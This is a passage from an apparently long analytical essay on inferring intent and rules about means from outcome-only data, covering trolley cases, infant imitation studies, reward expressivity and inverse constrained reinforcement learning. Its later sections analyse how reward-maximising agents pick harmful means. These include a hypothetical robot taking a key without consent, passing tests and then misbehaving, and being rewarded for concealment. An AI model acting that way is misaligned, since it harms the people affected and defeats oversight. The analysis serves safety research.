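The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If a bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the owner's plan works. By the same reasoning, if a courier knows that the neighbour hasn't agreed, the courier obliquely intends to take the key without consent.

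Oblique intent is easier to establish than direct intent because an observer doesn't need to know how much the person valued each result. The observer still needs to know what the person did and what they expected to happen. Outcome data alone don't include the person's actions, and records of any kind seldom include their expectations.

### Two trolleys and the same deaths

Philosophers often use runaway trolley cases to distinguish means from side effects. In the *side track* case, a trolley is heading for five people. Someone pulls a lever that sends it onto another track, where it kills one person. In the *loop* case, the other track curves back to the five, and the trolley stops before reaching them only because it hits the person on the loop. In both cases, one person dies and five live.

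On the side track, the rescue would work just as well if nobody were standing there, so the death is a side effect. On the loop, the collision saves the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that whoever pulls the lever in the loop case intends the trolley to hit the man. It doesn't imply that they intend him to die, because the collision would have stopped the trolley even if he had survived.

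That last distinction depends on treating the collision and the death as separate variables. If the model has one variable for both, the person counts as intending the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when someone can't imagine the man surviving. The choice of variables also matters in harmless cases. If a student values good grades and the job they lead to at 10 points each, their definition implies that the student studies for the grades but not for the job, unless the modeller adds another variable for the satisfaction of getting good grades.

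The *doctrine of double effect* explains why the distinction might matter morally. It permits an action with good and bad effects if the person intends the good ones, doesn't intend the bad ones as an end or as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. The doctrine permits pulling the lever in the side-track case. In the loop case, it forbids pulling the lever if being hit by a trolley is the bad effect, but arguably permits it if only the death counts. Oblique intent doesn't distinguish the two cases, since the death is virtually certain in both.

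People do judge the loop case less permissible. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a model of how an observer might reach such judgements:

1. The observer considers many possible people, who differ in whether they want anyone dead and whether they think loved ones count for more than strangers.
2. For each, the model works out the best plan and what that person would intend by it. The intended results are the smallest set whose removal from the problem would change the plan.
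3. The observer keeps the candidates who would have done what the real person did.
4. The model rates the action by combining the probability that the person intended harm, with a weight of 0.8, and the number of lives saved minus the number lost, with a weight of 0.2.

After seeing the action, the observer gives each candidate a probability proportional to

P(desires, norms) × P(intentions | desires, norms) × P(action | intentions).

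The researchers asked 100 people about 11 versions of the side track case. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the brother of the man at the switch. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, and whether the man threw it to kill the people on one track or to save those on the other. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it killed the brother. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97, and at 0.95 with only three of its five adjustable parameters.

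This is good evidence that people combine an action with its circumstances to infer what someone was trying to do, but weak evidence about how people tell means from side effects, because all 11 versions had the side track layout. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked only whether the model's prediction matched the direction of earlier findings. They also fitted the model's parameters to the same answers it was meant to explain.

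### What a result leaves out

One result can come from different intentions, as with the two couriers. A person can also intend a result that never happens. Ashton mentions an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely. The assassin intends to kill whether or not the bullet hits, so a record of results alone would leave out most such attempts.

A person can even cause the result they want without intending to at the time. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't intend to run anyone over.

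Ashton quotes an English murder trial in which the judge told the jury that they couldn't look inside the accused man's head and had to infer his intent from "what he did, what he said and all the circumstances of the case". A record of results omits the person's actions and usually their words.

Judging intent from actions can also lead to mistakes. Ashton's definition of direct intent lets an observer infer that a person aimed at a result if they could have chosen an action less likely to cause it. He argues that courts reason this way when they can't tell what someone wanted. Applied literally, though, the definition implies that the ordinary courier aimed to lock the neighbour out, since waiting would have been less likely to do that.

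### Infants who switch on a lamp with their heads

In psychology, *imitation* means faithfully reproducing what a demonstrator did. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, contrasts this with *emulation*, in which the learner copies the end result, the movement of the objects or the intention, but not the means. By these definitions, a robot is imitating if it clones recorded actions and emulating if it learns from the motion of a microwave door. A learner that could tell when the means mattered could choose between the two.

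In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported that infants could tell intended results from side effects. They showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free in one condition and held a blanket around her in the other. As Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) recount in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 69% of infants touched the lamp with their own heads after seeing the adult with free hands, but only 21% did so when her hands had been occupied.

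The proposed explanation is that infants reason about why the adult used her head. If her hands were free, she must have had some reason to use her head instead. If her hands were occupied, she had no better option, and an infant with free hands can ignore the method. The lamp lights up in both conditions, so an infant who saw only the lamp couldn't tell them apart.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* and got similar results. Ten of 14 infants (71%) copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and four of 14 (29%) when they were occupied. But the researchers suspected that the blanket wrapped around the adult was distracting the infants. In a new condition, the adult also wore the blanket during five minutes of play beforehand, so the infants could get used to it. Although her hands were still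 occupied, 11 of 15 infants (73%) copied the head touch.

This is a serious problem for the reasoning account, because these infants had more time to see that the adult couldn't use her hands. The researchers' other new condition, which placed distracting smiley faces beside an adult with free hands, was less decisive. Eight of 15 infants (53%) copied her, which wasn't significantly different from the rate in either original condition.

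Another group suggested that infants copy movements that fit their own posture. Infants lean on their hands to reach the lamp with their heads, as the adult did when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that other explanations fit that group's results. Posture also can't explain why infants copied the adult in the familiar blanket, since her hands weren't on the table.

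Heimann and colleagues ran two further studies with 63 children in all. Half the children copied the head touch after a delay in one study, and 42% did in the other. Neither study found a significant difference between visible and covered hands. The adults in these studies didn't pretend to be cold, so the children had less explanation for the blanket. Overall, the evidence that one-year-olds reason about means in this task is weak, because the groups are small and the effect depends on details of the procedure.

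Other experiments suggest that effort and speech help children to recognise an aim. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 70 infants aged 16 months, in which an adult used a rake to pull a toy car within reach. Infants learned more from this if the adult had first reached for the car, failed and said that she couldn't get it. They did worse in control conditions in which the car moved to draw their attention, or the adult stretched her arm towards an empty spot.

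Fagard and colleagues also review studies showing that children copy an adult's movement more often when it has no obvious goal. If an adult reaches towards a dot on a table, children tend to reach for the dot in their own way, but without the dot they are more likely to copy how the adult reached. They are also less likely to copy a method if the adult says "Whoops" than if the adult says "There".

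### Objects that move by themselves

Some experiments remove the demonstrator. In these "ghost" conditions, an object moves as if an invisible person were using it, which gives observers something close to state-only data. *The Ghosts in the Computer* (Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford, 2011) reports that children as young as 17 months can reproduce what they see in such conditions. In some earlier studies, a box opened by itself in one of two ways, such as sliding left or right, and children over two copied the way it had opened.

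Subiaul and colleagues gave four-year-olds the harder task of touching three pictures on a screen in the right order, which they had about a one in six chance of guessing. After practising on the computer, 43% to 50% of the children got a new order right at the first attempt when the computer had highlighted the pictures by itself, compared with 57% to 69% when a person had demonstrated the order. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

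Children without the practice learned nothing measurable from the computer alone. Only 5% to 11% got the order right, compared with 65% when a person demonstrated it. The 65% figure fell to 35% when the pictures the person touched didn't match the ones the computer highlighted. An action-free demonstration can therefore be enough for someone who already knows how the task works, but a newcomer may need to see a person do it.

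In every condition, the children described the computer as having some agency, but those who attributed more agency to it weren't reliably better at the task. Earlier work found that people of all ages see goals in objects that start moving by themselves or approach a target by varying routes. So a viewer's sense that a motion has a purpose is poor evidence that a person intended it.

### When a path gives the aim away

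The case for state-only data is stronger if the record includes more than the final result. People rarely go to trouble for things they don't want, and a detailed state sequence can show the trouble they took. If the sequence includes the courier's position, it may show the courier standing at the neighbour's door until someone opens it, or going straight to the hook while the house is dark. Either path is strong evidence about whether the courier asked, even though nobody labelled the actions.

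A longer sequence can also correct a bad first impression. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trolley heading for one person. Throwing a switch sends it towards five others, which looks terrible, but throwing a second switch further along sends it onto an empty track and saves everyone. An observer who sees both switches move can work out the plan without seeing anyone throw them.

This stops working when two aims lead to the same path. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Its runs would have looked the same whether it had learned to collect the coin or to reach the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and carried on to the end. A program trained with coins in varied places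 headed for the coin.

A change in the circumstances settled the matter, which even a log of every button press in the original levels wouldn't have done. Ward and colleagues base a second definition of intent on this idea. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes how the agent behaves, provided the same rules against unnecessary variables and settings hold. They prove that this agrees with their original definition for an agent that responds optimally to every change and departs from its usual alternative only when it gains from departing.

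The test would let an observer tell the ordinary courier from the one with the grudge by the location of the key alone. If somebody else has already carried the parcel inside, the ordinary courier has no reason to touch the key, but the one with the grudge takes it anyway. People don't always adapt so neatly, though, and an ordinary courier might pick up the key out of habit.

Changing the circumstances can also change more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence named the explosive, so it may have revealed what the instructions were for, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

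An observer also can't infer intent from a path when the important action leaves no trace in it. A courier who phoned that morning for permission to use the key may follow the same path as one who never asked.

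## Whether a reward can express rules about means

A reward that depends only on states could penalize taking a key without asking if the description of each state included that fact, just as it can include the fact that a parcel is behind a gate. Such a reward could therefore express most of what people care about, including means. But a learner that doesn't see people's actions would still lack data on the means they used.

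### Adding the means to the state

A state-only reward can fit the original courier if the recorded state includes the parcel's location and how the courier last tried to get the key: by asking, by taking it, or not at all. Asking and taking then lead to different states. The courier asks 79 times as often as they take, which in the noisy-choice model with λ = 1 corresponds to a difference of 4.37 points. Any penalty for taking the key comes one step later, and with γ = 0.5 the courier discounts it by half, so a one-off penalty of 8.74 points in any state marked "key taken without asking" produces exactly this behaviour.

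The data improve too, since the record now shows how often the courier asked and how often they took the key. But this record includes the courier's actions, relabeled as parts of the state. In any decision problem, a designer can add the last action to the description of the state. The sequence of states then records the actions, so a state-only reward can express any preference between them. Limiting a reward to states therefore restricts what it can express only once someone has decided what a state includes. Someone also has to find out whether the courier asked, and a silent camera pointed at the gate can't record that, however many states the designer defines.

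The designer must also choose which facts to add to the state. Besides whether the courier asked, it may matter whether the neighbour understood the request, agreed freely, or agreed only for that day. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. Each new state also adds an undetermined value to the reward.

### The same dispute in ethics

Philosophers have a parallel dispute. Consequentialist theories rank outcomes and require people to bring about the best one available. Other theories forbid certain acts, such as lying or breaking promises, even when the results would be better. In 1993, James Dreier argued that these other theories can be rewritten as rankings of outcomes. Douglas Portmore later proposed doing this by including in the ranking whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right. If the theory forbids breaking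 promises, an outcome that includes a broken promise ranks lower. The rewritten theory is meant to give the same verdicts as the original.

A simple ranking of this kind gives the wrong verdict in some cases. Suppose Ann can stop two other people from breaking their promises only by breaking one of her own. If each broken promise makes the outcome worse by the same amount, then according to the ranking Ann should break hers. Someone who thinks promise-breaking is forbidden would say she should keep it. In 1974, Robert Nozick distinguished between aiming to minimise violations of a rule and treating the rule as a *side constraint*, which limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations overall.

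The recipe can still work if the ranking differs from person to person. In Ann's ranking, one promise broken by Ann is worse than two broken by other people. If Ann would also be the one breaking the other two promises, at a later time, the ranking has to depend on time as well, so that one promise she breaks now is worse than two she would break later.

Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that if consequentialism has a definite meaning, some theories can't be recast as consequentialist. His definition requires that a single ranking apply to everyone, that some option always be permissible, and that verdicts in different choices be consistent with each other. This excludes a theory that tells Ann to keep her promise while others break theirs because the promise is hers. It also excludes theories with true dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Dreier and Portmore allow rankings that differ between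 people, so the disagreement is partly about which theories count as consequentialist.

A machine that learns from Ann has to know whose promises count. If it ranks outcomes by whether Ann breaks her promises, it has no reason to keep its own, and may have a reason to stop Ann from breaking hers.

### Why a penalty is not a side constraint

Ordinary rewards have the problem Nozick described because they are summed over time. Suppose a courier loses c points for each key taken without asking, and can take one today to avoid having to take two tomorrow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the courier loses c points by taking one today and 1.8c by taking two tomorrow, so it takes one today. A higher penalty doesn't help, because it increases both losses by the same factor. With a lower discount factor of γ = 0.5, the courier would still take one key today to avoid taking three tomorrow.

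An alternative is constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns as much reward as it can within stated limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft constraints from hard ones. A soft constraint caps the expected total cost, so it permits violations as long as they are rare enough on average. A hard constraint keeps the cost at its minimum, usually zero, which is much closer to what Nozick meant.

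Hard constraints can forbid every action available to an agent, much like the dilemmas in Brown's argument. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these situations "empty states" and also forbid any action certain to lead to one. An agent already in an empty state gets no guidance from the constraints, whereas a reward would still rank its options.

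### Taking turns with two neighbours

Some rules can't be expressed as a reward unless the state includes more of the past. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask when a reward can make a chosen set of policies better than all the others. They consider Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Their small example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes each action in exactly one of the states.

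A courier could face the same problem. Suppose the neighbours on the left and right both have keys, and the courier makes one delivery in the morning and one in the evening. To share the burden, the courier should borrow a key from each neighbour once, in either order. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for borrowing from the left and right neighbours in the morning, and L₂ and R₂ the discounted rewards for doing so in the evening.

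- The acceptable plans earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂.
- The unacceptable plans earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂.

The totals for the two acceptable plans and the totals for the two unacceptable plans both add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so no choice of numbers can express the rule by making both acceptable plans earn more than the unacceptable ones.

A reward can express rules about means if it depends on past events. If the evening state includes which neighbour lent the key that morning, the reward can express a rule to borrow from the other neighbour by giving one point for doing so. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple way of constructing states resolves a counterexample of this sort. Abel and colleagues leave history-based rewards to future work, and doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning in general, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.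 An observer would also need a record of what happened that morning.

Another remedy is to keep several scores. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of policies that don't involve chance. In the courier's case, one score could count loans from the left and another could count loans from the right, with at least one of each required.

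Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. People's rules aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer from this how often a Markov reward would fail to express a real rule. For any particular case, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

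One of their theorems shows that, for some tasks, each of several environments has a reward that expresses the task, but no single reward expresses it in all of them. This matters more for a machine that has to work in many places. An observer might find a reward for each gate that expresses a rule perfectly there, and still have no single reward to give a robot that works at all the gates.

Giving a reward memory doesn't let it express every rule either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with linear temporal logic, which makes statements about whole sequences of events, such as "the courier never takes a key". It proves that this logic can express an ordering of policies that neither Markov rewards nor reward machines, which add a limited memory of past events, can express. Under the logic, an arbitrarily small change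 in a policy can make its score jump, which can't happen with a Markov reward. A courier who works forever and has zero chance of taking a key each day never breaks the rule, but one with a daily chance of one in a million will almost certainly break it eventually. The chance of perfect compliance drops from 1 to 0, while the discounted reward hardly changes. The difference matters much less over a real career, because the second courier still has a 99% chance of never taking a key in 10,000 working days.

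### Inferring rules from the shortcuts people avoid

Some rules are better expressed as constraints than as rewards, so an observer can try to infer constraints directly. Usually, the observer is assumed to know the reward already and looks for high-reward options that the demonstrator never takes. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two bridges. A lion occupies the shorter one, so an expert takes the longer one. A learner trained in a simulator without the lion would take the shorter bridge, but after watching the expert it can infer that this bridge is off limits, without knowing why.

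Scobee and Sastry use a version of the noisy-choice model that applies to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(R(path))/Z

The probability of a permitted path is exp(R(path))/Z, where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Forbidding something removes paths from this sum, which makes every remaining path more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the paths with the most total probability without excluding anything the demonstrator did.

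For example, suppose taking the key is quicker than asking for it, and the observer calculates that a courier with no rule against taking it would take it on 60% of trips and ask on the other 40%. The probability that the courier asks ten times in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, without the rule and 1 with it. Ten requests in a row are therefore about 9,500 times more likely if the courier has the rule.

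Without limits, this reasoning would forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by considering only simple constraints, each on one state, action or feature. They add constraints one at a time and stop when the fit barely improves. In a test on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, the method missed a ban on one diagonal move because agents would hardly ever have chosen that move anyway. So the method can't find rules against things people don't want to do.

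The method also requires that the demonstrator never break a constraint, since a single violation in the demonstrations rules that constraint out. The original courier occasionally takes the key, so with enough data the method would almost certainly rule out a constraint against taking keys.

Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of simple constraints with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed in each state. They trained it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line, then used the learned constraint to train a simple moving point and a robot with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as experts. A rival method based on GAIL had done just as well on the original robot, but it learned constraints that were too broad, and the new agents trained with them received less reward than agents that ignored the rule.

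### A rule, a cost or an inability

Scobee and Sastry also tested their method on people. They recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, and used earlier walks through the empty space to estimate the reward. The method correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle, though it also marked three clear spots as blocked. This is encouraging, but the test used a physical obstacle, so it doesn't show that the method can find a moral rule.

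Their definition of a constraint covers both rules and physical limits. In one example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because its engine can't. A car with a better engine should keep to the speed limit but needn't copy the slow acceleration. The observed driving doesn't show which limit comes from a rule and which from the engine.

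*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that people leave out shortcuts because they can't take them. Its demonstrators are slow because they steer a robot arm with a joystick that can't move it along every axis at once. The method rewards states by how close they are in time to the goal and ignores the actions, so the robot is free to find quicker routes. A real arm trained this way finished a task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for one that copied the demonstrations. Treating every missing shortcut as forbidden would have been a mistake here, but assuming that the courier was merely unable to take a shortcut could be a worse one.

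Even when an observer is right that there is a rule, the constraint it learns depends on the demonstrator's abilities. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who has to avoid a tree, and so must also avoid any combination of position and speed from which hitting it is inevitable. They prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers this larger set of states rather than the location of the tree. The set depends on how well the vehicle can turn and stop, and their simulations with an agile and a clumsy vehicle roughly matched the theory. A constraint learned from a clumsy demonstrator therefore makes an agile robot too cautious. They suggest comparing demonstrators with different abilities and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid.

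A strong dislike can also look like a rule. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a short route worth 10 points and a longer one worth 9. If someone always takes the longer route, either a ban on the short route or a penalty of, say, 1.5 points for using it would explain their behaviour. If the longer route's value then falls to 8 points, someone who faces the penalty switches to the short route, which is worth 8.5 points to them, while someone who obeys the ban doesn't. More observations of the original choice wouldn't have distinguished the two.

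The same ambiguity affects limits on how often someone does something. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, a constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with a modified reward. For example, a courier who is indifferent between asking and taking the key, but limits taking it to 1% of decisions, can behave like one who dislikes taking it by 4.37 points. Suppose the neighbour then moves to the fifth floor, which makes asking 3 points worse. If we treat each delivery as a single decision, the courier with the dislike takes the key 4% of the time, while the courier with the limit still takes it 1% of the time. An observer who models the limit as a penalty would have to raise that penalty to 5.79 points.

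### Constraints without actions

Some of these methods need only states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes learning a constraint by training a classifier to distinguish the states an expert visits from those a learner visits. Anwar and colleagues used only positions when they transferred their constraint to the moving point. States are enough for learning rules about where an agent may go, but the parcel record isn't enough for these methods to learn a rule against taking the key.

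Knowing the reward does provide a faint clue. Suppose each delivery is a single decision, λ = 1, and asking and taking are each worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 points more than waiting. In the noisy-choice model, a courier who may do either will try 80% of the time and deliver 72% of parcels. A courier who may do only one will try two thirds of the time and deliver 60%. An observer certain of the reward could therefore infer from a 60% delivery rate that one option is closed.

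But the observer couldn't tell whether the rule was against asking or against taking, since both would have the same effect. The clue also disappears if the reward is uncertain. If trying is worth 1.39 points more than waiting, a courier with only one option also delivers 72% of parcels.

### How people learn rules about actions

People often learn rules from very little evidence. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people think of social norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting, separate from what each person wants. They gave 200 participants in the US short stories about littering and about returning a tray in a restaurant. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist if a diner left the tray, but more likely again if an onlooker then asked the diner to return it. They also expected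 diners to be more likely to return their trays if there was a norm, whether or not the diners wanted to.

The researchers' three models of this reasoning correlated with participants' judgements about the tray story at 0.94 or higher. However, a model with no norms also reached 0.94, so the correlations are weak evidence that people reason this way. The direct effect of the onlooker's request is more informative, and a record of where the trays ended up would omit that request.

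*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to machines, inferring shared constraints and individual preferences together from experts with different objectives. If people with very different aims all avoid the same shortcut, they are more likely to share a rule or an inability than to all happen to dislike it.

Tan and Ong mention work by Shaun Nichols and colleagues from 2016 on why people tend to learn rules about acts instead of rules about outcomes. Nichols and colleagues' explanation relies on the *size principle*. If a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit every example, the narrow one is more likely, because the broad one would probably have produced more varied examples. Suppose a rule h forbids |h| kinds of behaviour, and a teacher picks examples of violations at random. If all n examples fit the rule, then

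P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ.

If any example doesn't fit, the probability is zero.

Imagine a child who hears adults criticise people over keys. The rule might be "don't take someone's key without asking" or "don't let anyone be without their key". Suppose the first rule covers four kinds of incident, and the second covers the same four and six more, such as finding a lost key and not returning it. A single example of taking a key favours the narrower rule by 10/4, or 2.5 to 1. Four such examples favour it by 2.5⁴, or about 39 to 1. One criticism of somebody who failed to return a lost key would eliminate the narrower rule. In experiments by Nichols and colleagues, adults who saw only examples of people doing something generally inferred that an invented rule forbade doing it, but did not forbid leaving in place what someone else had done.

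This reasoning needs examples that show what people did. If each example records only that a neighbour ended up without a key, both rules predict it with certainty, so the odds stay 1 to 1 however many examples there are. An adult also tells the child when something is wrong, whereas the record of the courier's parcels contains no criticism.

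## When outcome-only rewards lead to harmful means

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an objective covering one part of the world may imply indifference to everything else, so a machine that optimises it might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. A reward learned from results alone is an objective of this kind, because it covers only what the record contains. The argument that such a reward leads to harmful means has four premises:

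1. The learned reward is the same for all means that lead to the same recorded result.
2. The system can use means that the demonstrators never or hardly ever used.
3. Some of those means are harmful, and also cheaper or more likely to work.
4. The system does whatever earns the most reward.

If all four hold, the system will use harmful means, even though nothing in its reward favours harm.

### The neighbour is out

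Suppose a robot has taken over the courier's job, and its learned reward is 1 if the parcel gets inside and 0 otherwise. It has one decision to make, whether to ask the neighbour or take the key from its hook. The neighbour is out and may not answer the phone, so asking succeeds with probability 0.3, while taking the key succeeds with probability 0.95.

The expected reward is 0.95 for taking the key, 0.3 for asking and 0 for waiting, so taking the key scores 0.65 higher than asking. If the reward also subtracted c points for taking the key without asking, taking it would be worth 0.95 − c, and asking would be the better choice for any c above 0.65.

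The human courier might well have chosen differently. One reward that fitted the courier's full record valued having the parcel inside at 4 points, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under that reward, if the neighbour is out only today, the better odds from taking the key are worth 0.65 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.3 points, far less than the 4.37-point preference for asking.

On an ordinary day, asking and taking both succeed 90% of the time, and the robot's reward gives it no reason to prefer either. A robot that happened to break such ties by asking could pass months of tests at the gate and then take the key on the first day nobody was home.

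### Does the reward treat all means alike?

Harmful means often leave traces, and a richer record would include some of them. If the record showed the neighbour coming home and searching for the key, a learned reward could score that scene lower than an ordinary delivery. This is a good objection to the claim that the reward is the same whatever means are used, although it doesn't cover harms that leave no trace. The objection also assumes that the learned reward responds to the details in the record.

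In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The rewards came from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. Before training, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successful attempts and 0.61 to attempts that opened the upper drawer instead, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. The score barely distinguished the two outcomes, even though the images showed which drawer was open.

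Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

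The drawer example shows how training can increase a behaviour that people don't want when it earns the same reward as one they do want. It doesn't test harmful means, though, because opening the wrong drawer is itself a bad result.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also found a way to keep training from making the robot open the wrong drawer more often. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward. The same fix wouldn't help in the gate example, because the parcel would still be inside after the key was put back on its hook, and the robot would still get its full reward.

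### Means that people leave unused

An agent doesn't need superhuman abilities to use means that people don't. People leave many options unused because they object to them, and an agent may find some of these easy. Taking a key from a hook, for example, is probably easier for a robot than holding a conversation. Today's robots do struggle with tasks that people find easy, which makes them less likely to have means that people lack. This limitation applies much less to software agents, which can already edit thousands of records in seconds.

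The demonstrators' circumstances can also hide an option. Taking the key becomes attractive only when asking stops working. A courier whose neighbour was always home had little reason to take it, so even a complete log of that courier's actions might contain no example of doing so.

### When harm is the surer route

Harmful means often work less well because people resist them, punish them and stop cooperating afterwards. Suppose the robot can never use the key again if the neighbour notices it missing. Each later delivery would have succeeded with probability 0.9, so with a discount factor of 0.5, the future deliveries are worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.9 points. That exceeds the 0.65 points gained by taking the key today, so a robot that counts future deliveries will ask.

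This protection depends on the neighbour noticing. If the neighbour notices with probability q, the expected loss is 0.9q, and the robot asks only if q is above about 0.72. A robot that can put the key back before the neighbour returns has no such reason to ask. Future consequences therefore discourage harmful means only when someone is likely to notice, and they also reward concealment.

Harmful means earn higher rewards more often in some activities than in others. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward right steps. They expect this to be less true in other domains. For instance, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

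### Matching a record and maximising a reward

A system that copies people tries to match their results rather than maximise a reward in the ordinary sense. Suppose the record includes days when the neighbour was out and the courier phoned, and the parcel got inside on 30% of them. An imitator trained to match the record will also aim for 30%, while a robot that maximises deliveries will reach 95%. Matching therefore keeps a system's results close to people's, and an observer who can't see any actions could still recognise a much higher delivery rate as a warning sign.

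But the theorem from Yang and colleagues implies that an imitator can match people's outcomes without using methods similar to theirs, which weren't recorded. It can reach 30% by phoning every day, or by taking the key on 32% of days and waiting on the rest.

Matching recorded outcomes can even push an imitator towards the harmful means. Suppose the record covers only days when the neighbour was home, and 72% of parcels got inside on those days. The imitator now has to match that rate with the neighbour away. Asking every time would get only 30% inside, so the imitator has to take the key in at least 65% of its decisions.

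Developers often combine the two approaches by maximising a reward while penalising departures from a reference policy π₀. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is the expected reward of action a. A large β keeps the system close to the reference, and a small one lets it pursue the reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues use the same formula for whole attempts, and derive a rule for the early stages of training. An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for the attempts it competes with.

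Here is how often the robot takes the key when the neighbour is out, for two reference policies. The first is the courier's real policy of asking 79% of the time, taking the key 1% and waiting 20%. The second is the policy of asking 40% of the time, taking the key 40% and waiting 20%, which an observer would infer from the parcel record by assuming a state-only reward.

| β | Reference is the courier's real policy | Reference is inferred from the parcels |
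|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 40% |
| 1 | 2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 99.8% |

With the real policy as the reference, weak optimisation does little harm. At β = 0.5, asking rises from 79% to 84% and taking also rises, much as success and wrong-drawer failures rose together in the drawer experiment. Taking replaces asking only under stronger optimisation. With the inferred policy as the reference, the penalty gives almost no protection, because that policy already takes the key 40% of the time. Penalising departures from people's behaviour therefore works only if their actual behaviour is known.

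Another way to avoid maximising the learned reward is to treat it as incomplete evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine interpret its reward in light of the particular situations the designer had in mind. In a new situation, the machine considers other objectives the designer might have had and plans cautiously. The paper reports that this can reduce harmful side effects.

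This is the best objection to the premise that the system maximises its reward. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that taking the key should carry a penalty of 2 points. The expected penalty is 1 point, which is more than the 0.65-point advantage of taking the key over asking, so the robot asks. But that suspicion can't come from the parcel record, which fits a penalty for asking equally well. If the robot thinks that exactly one of the two actions carries the penalty, and has no idea which, then asking is worth −0.7 points on average and taking the key −0.05. Both are negative, so the robot waits. To be cautious about the right action, it needs another source of knowledge about what people object to, such as written text or somebody it can ask.

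### Agents with targets and rules

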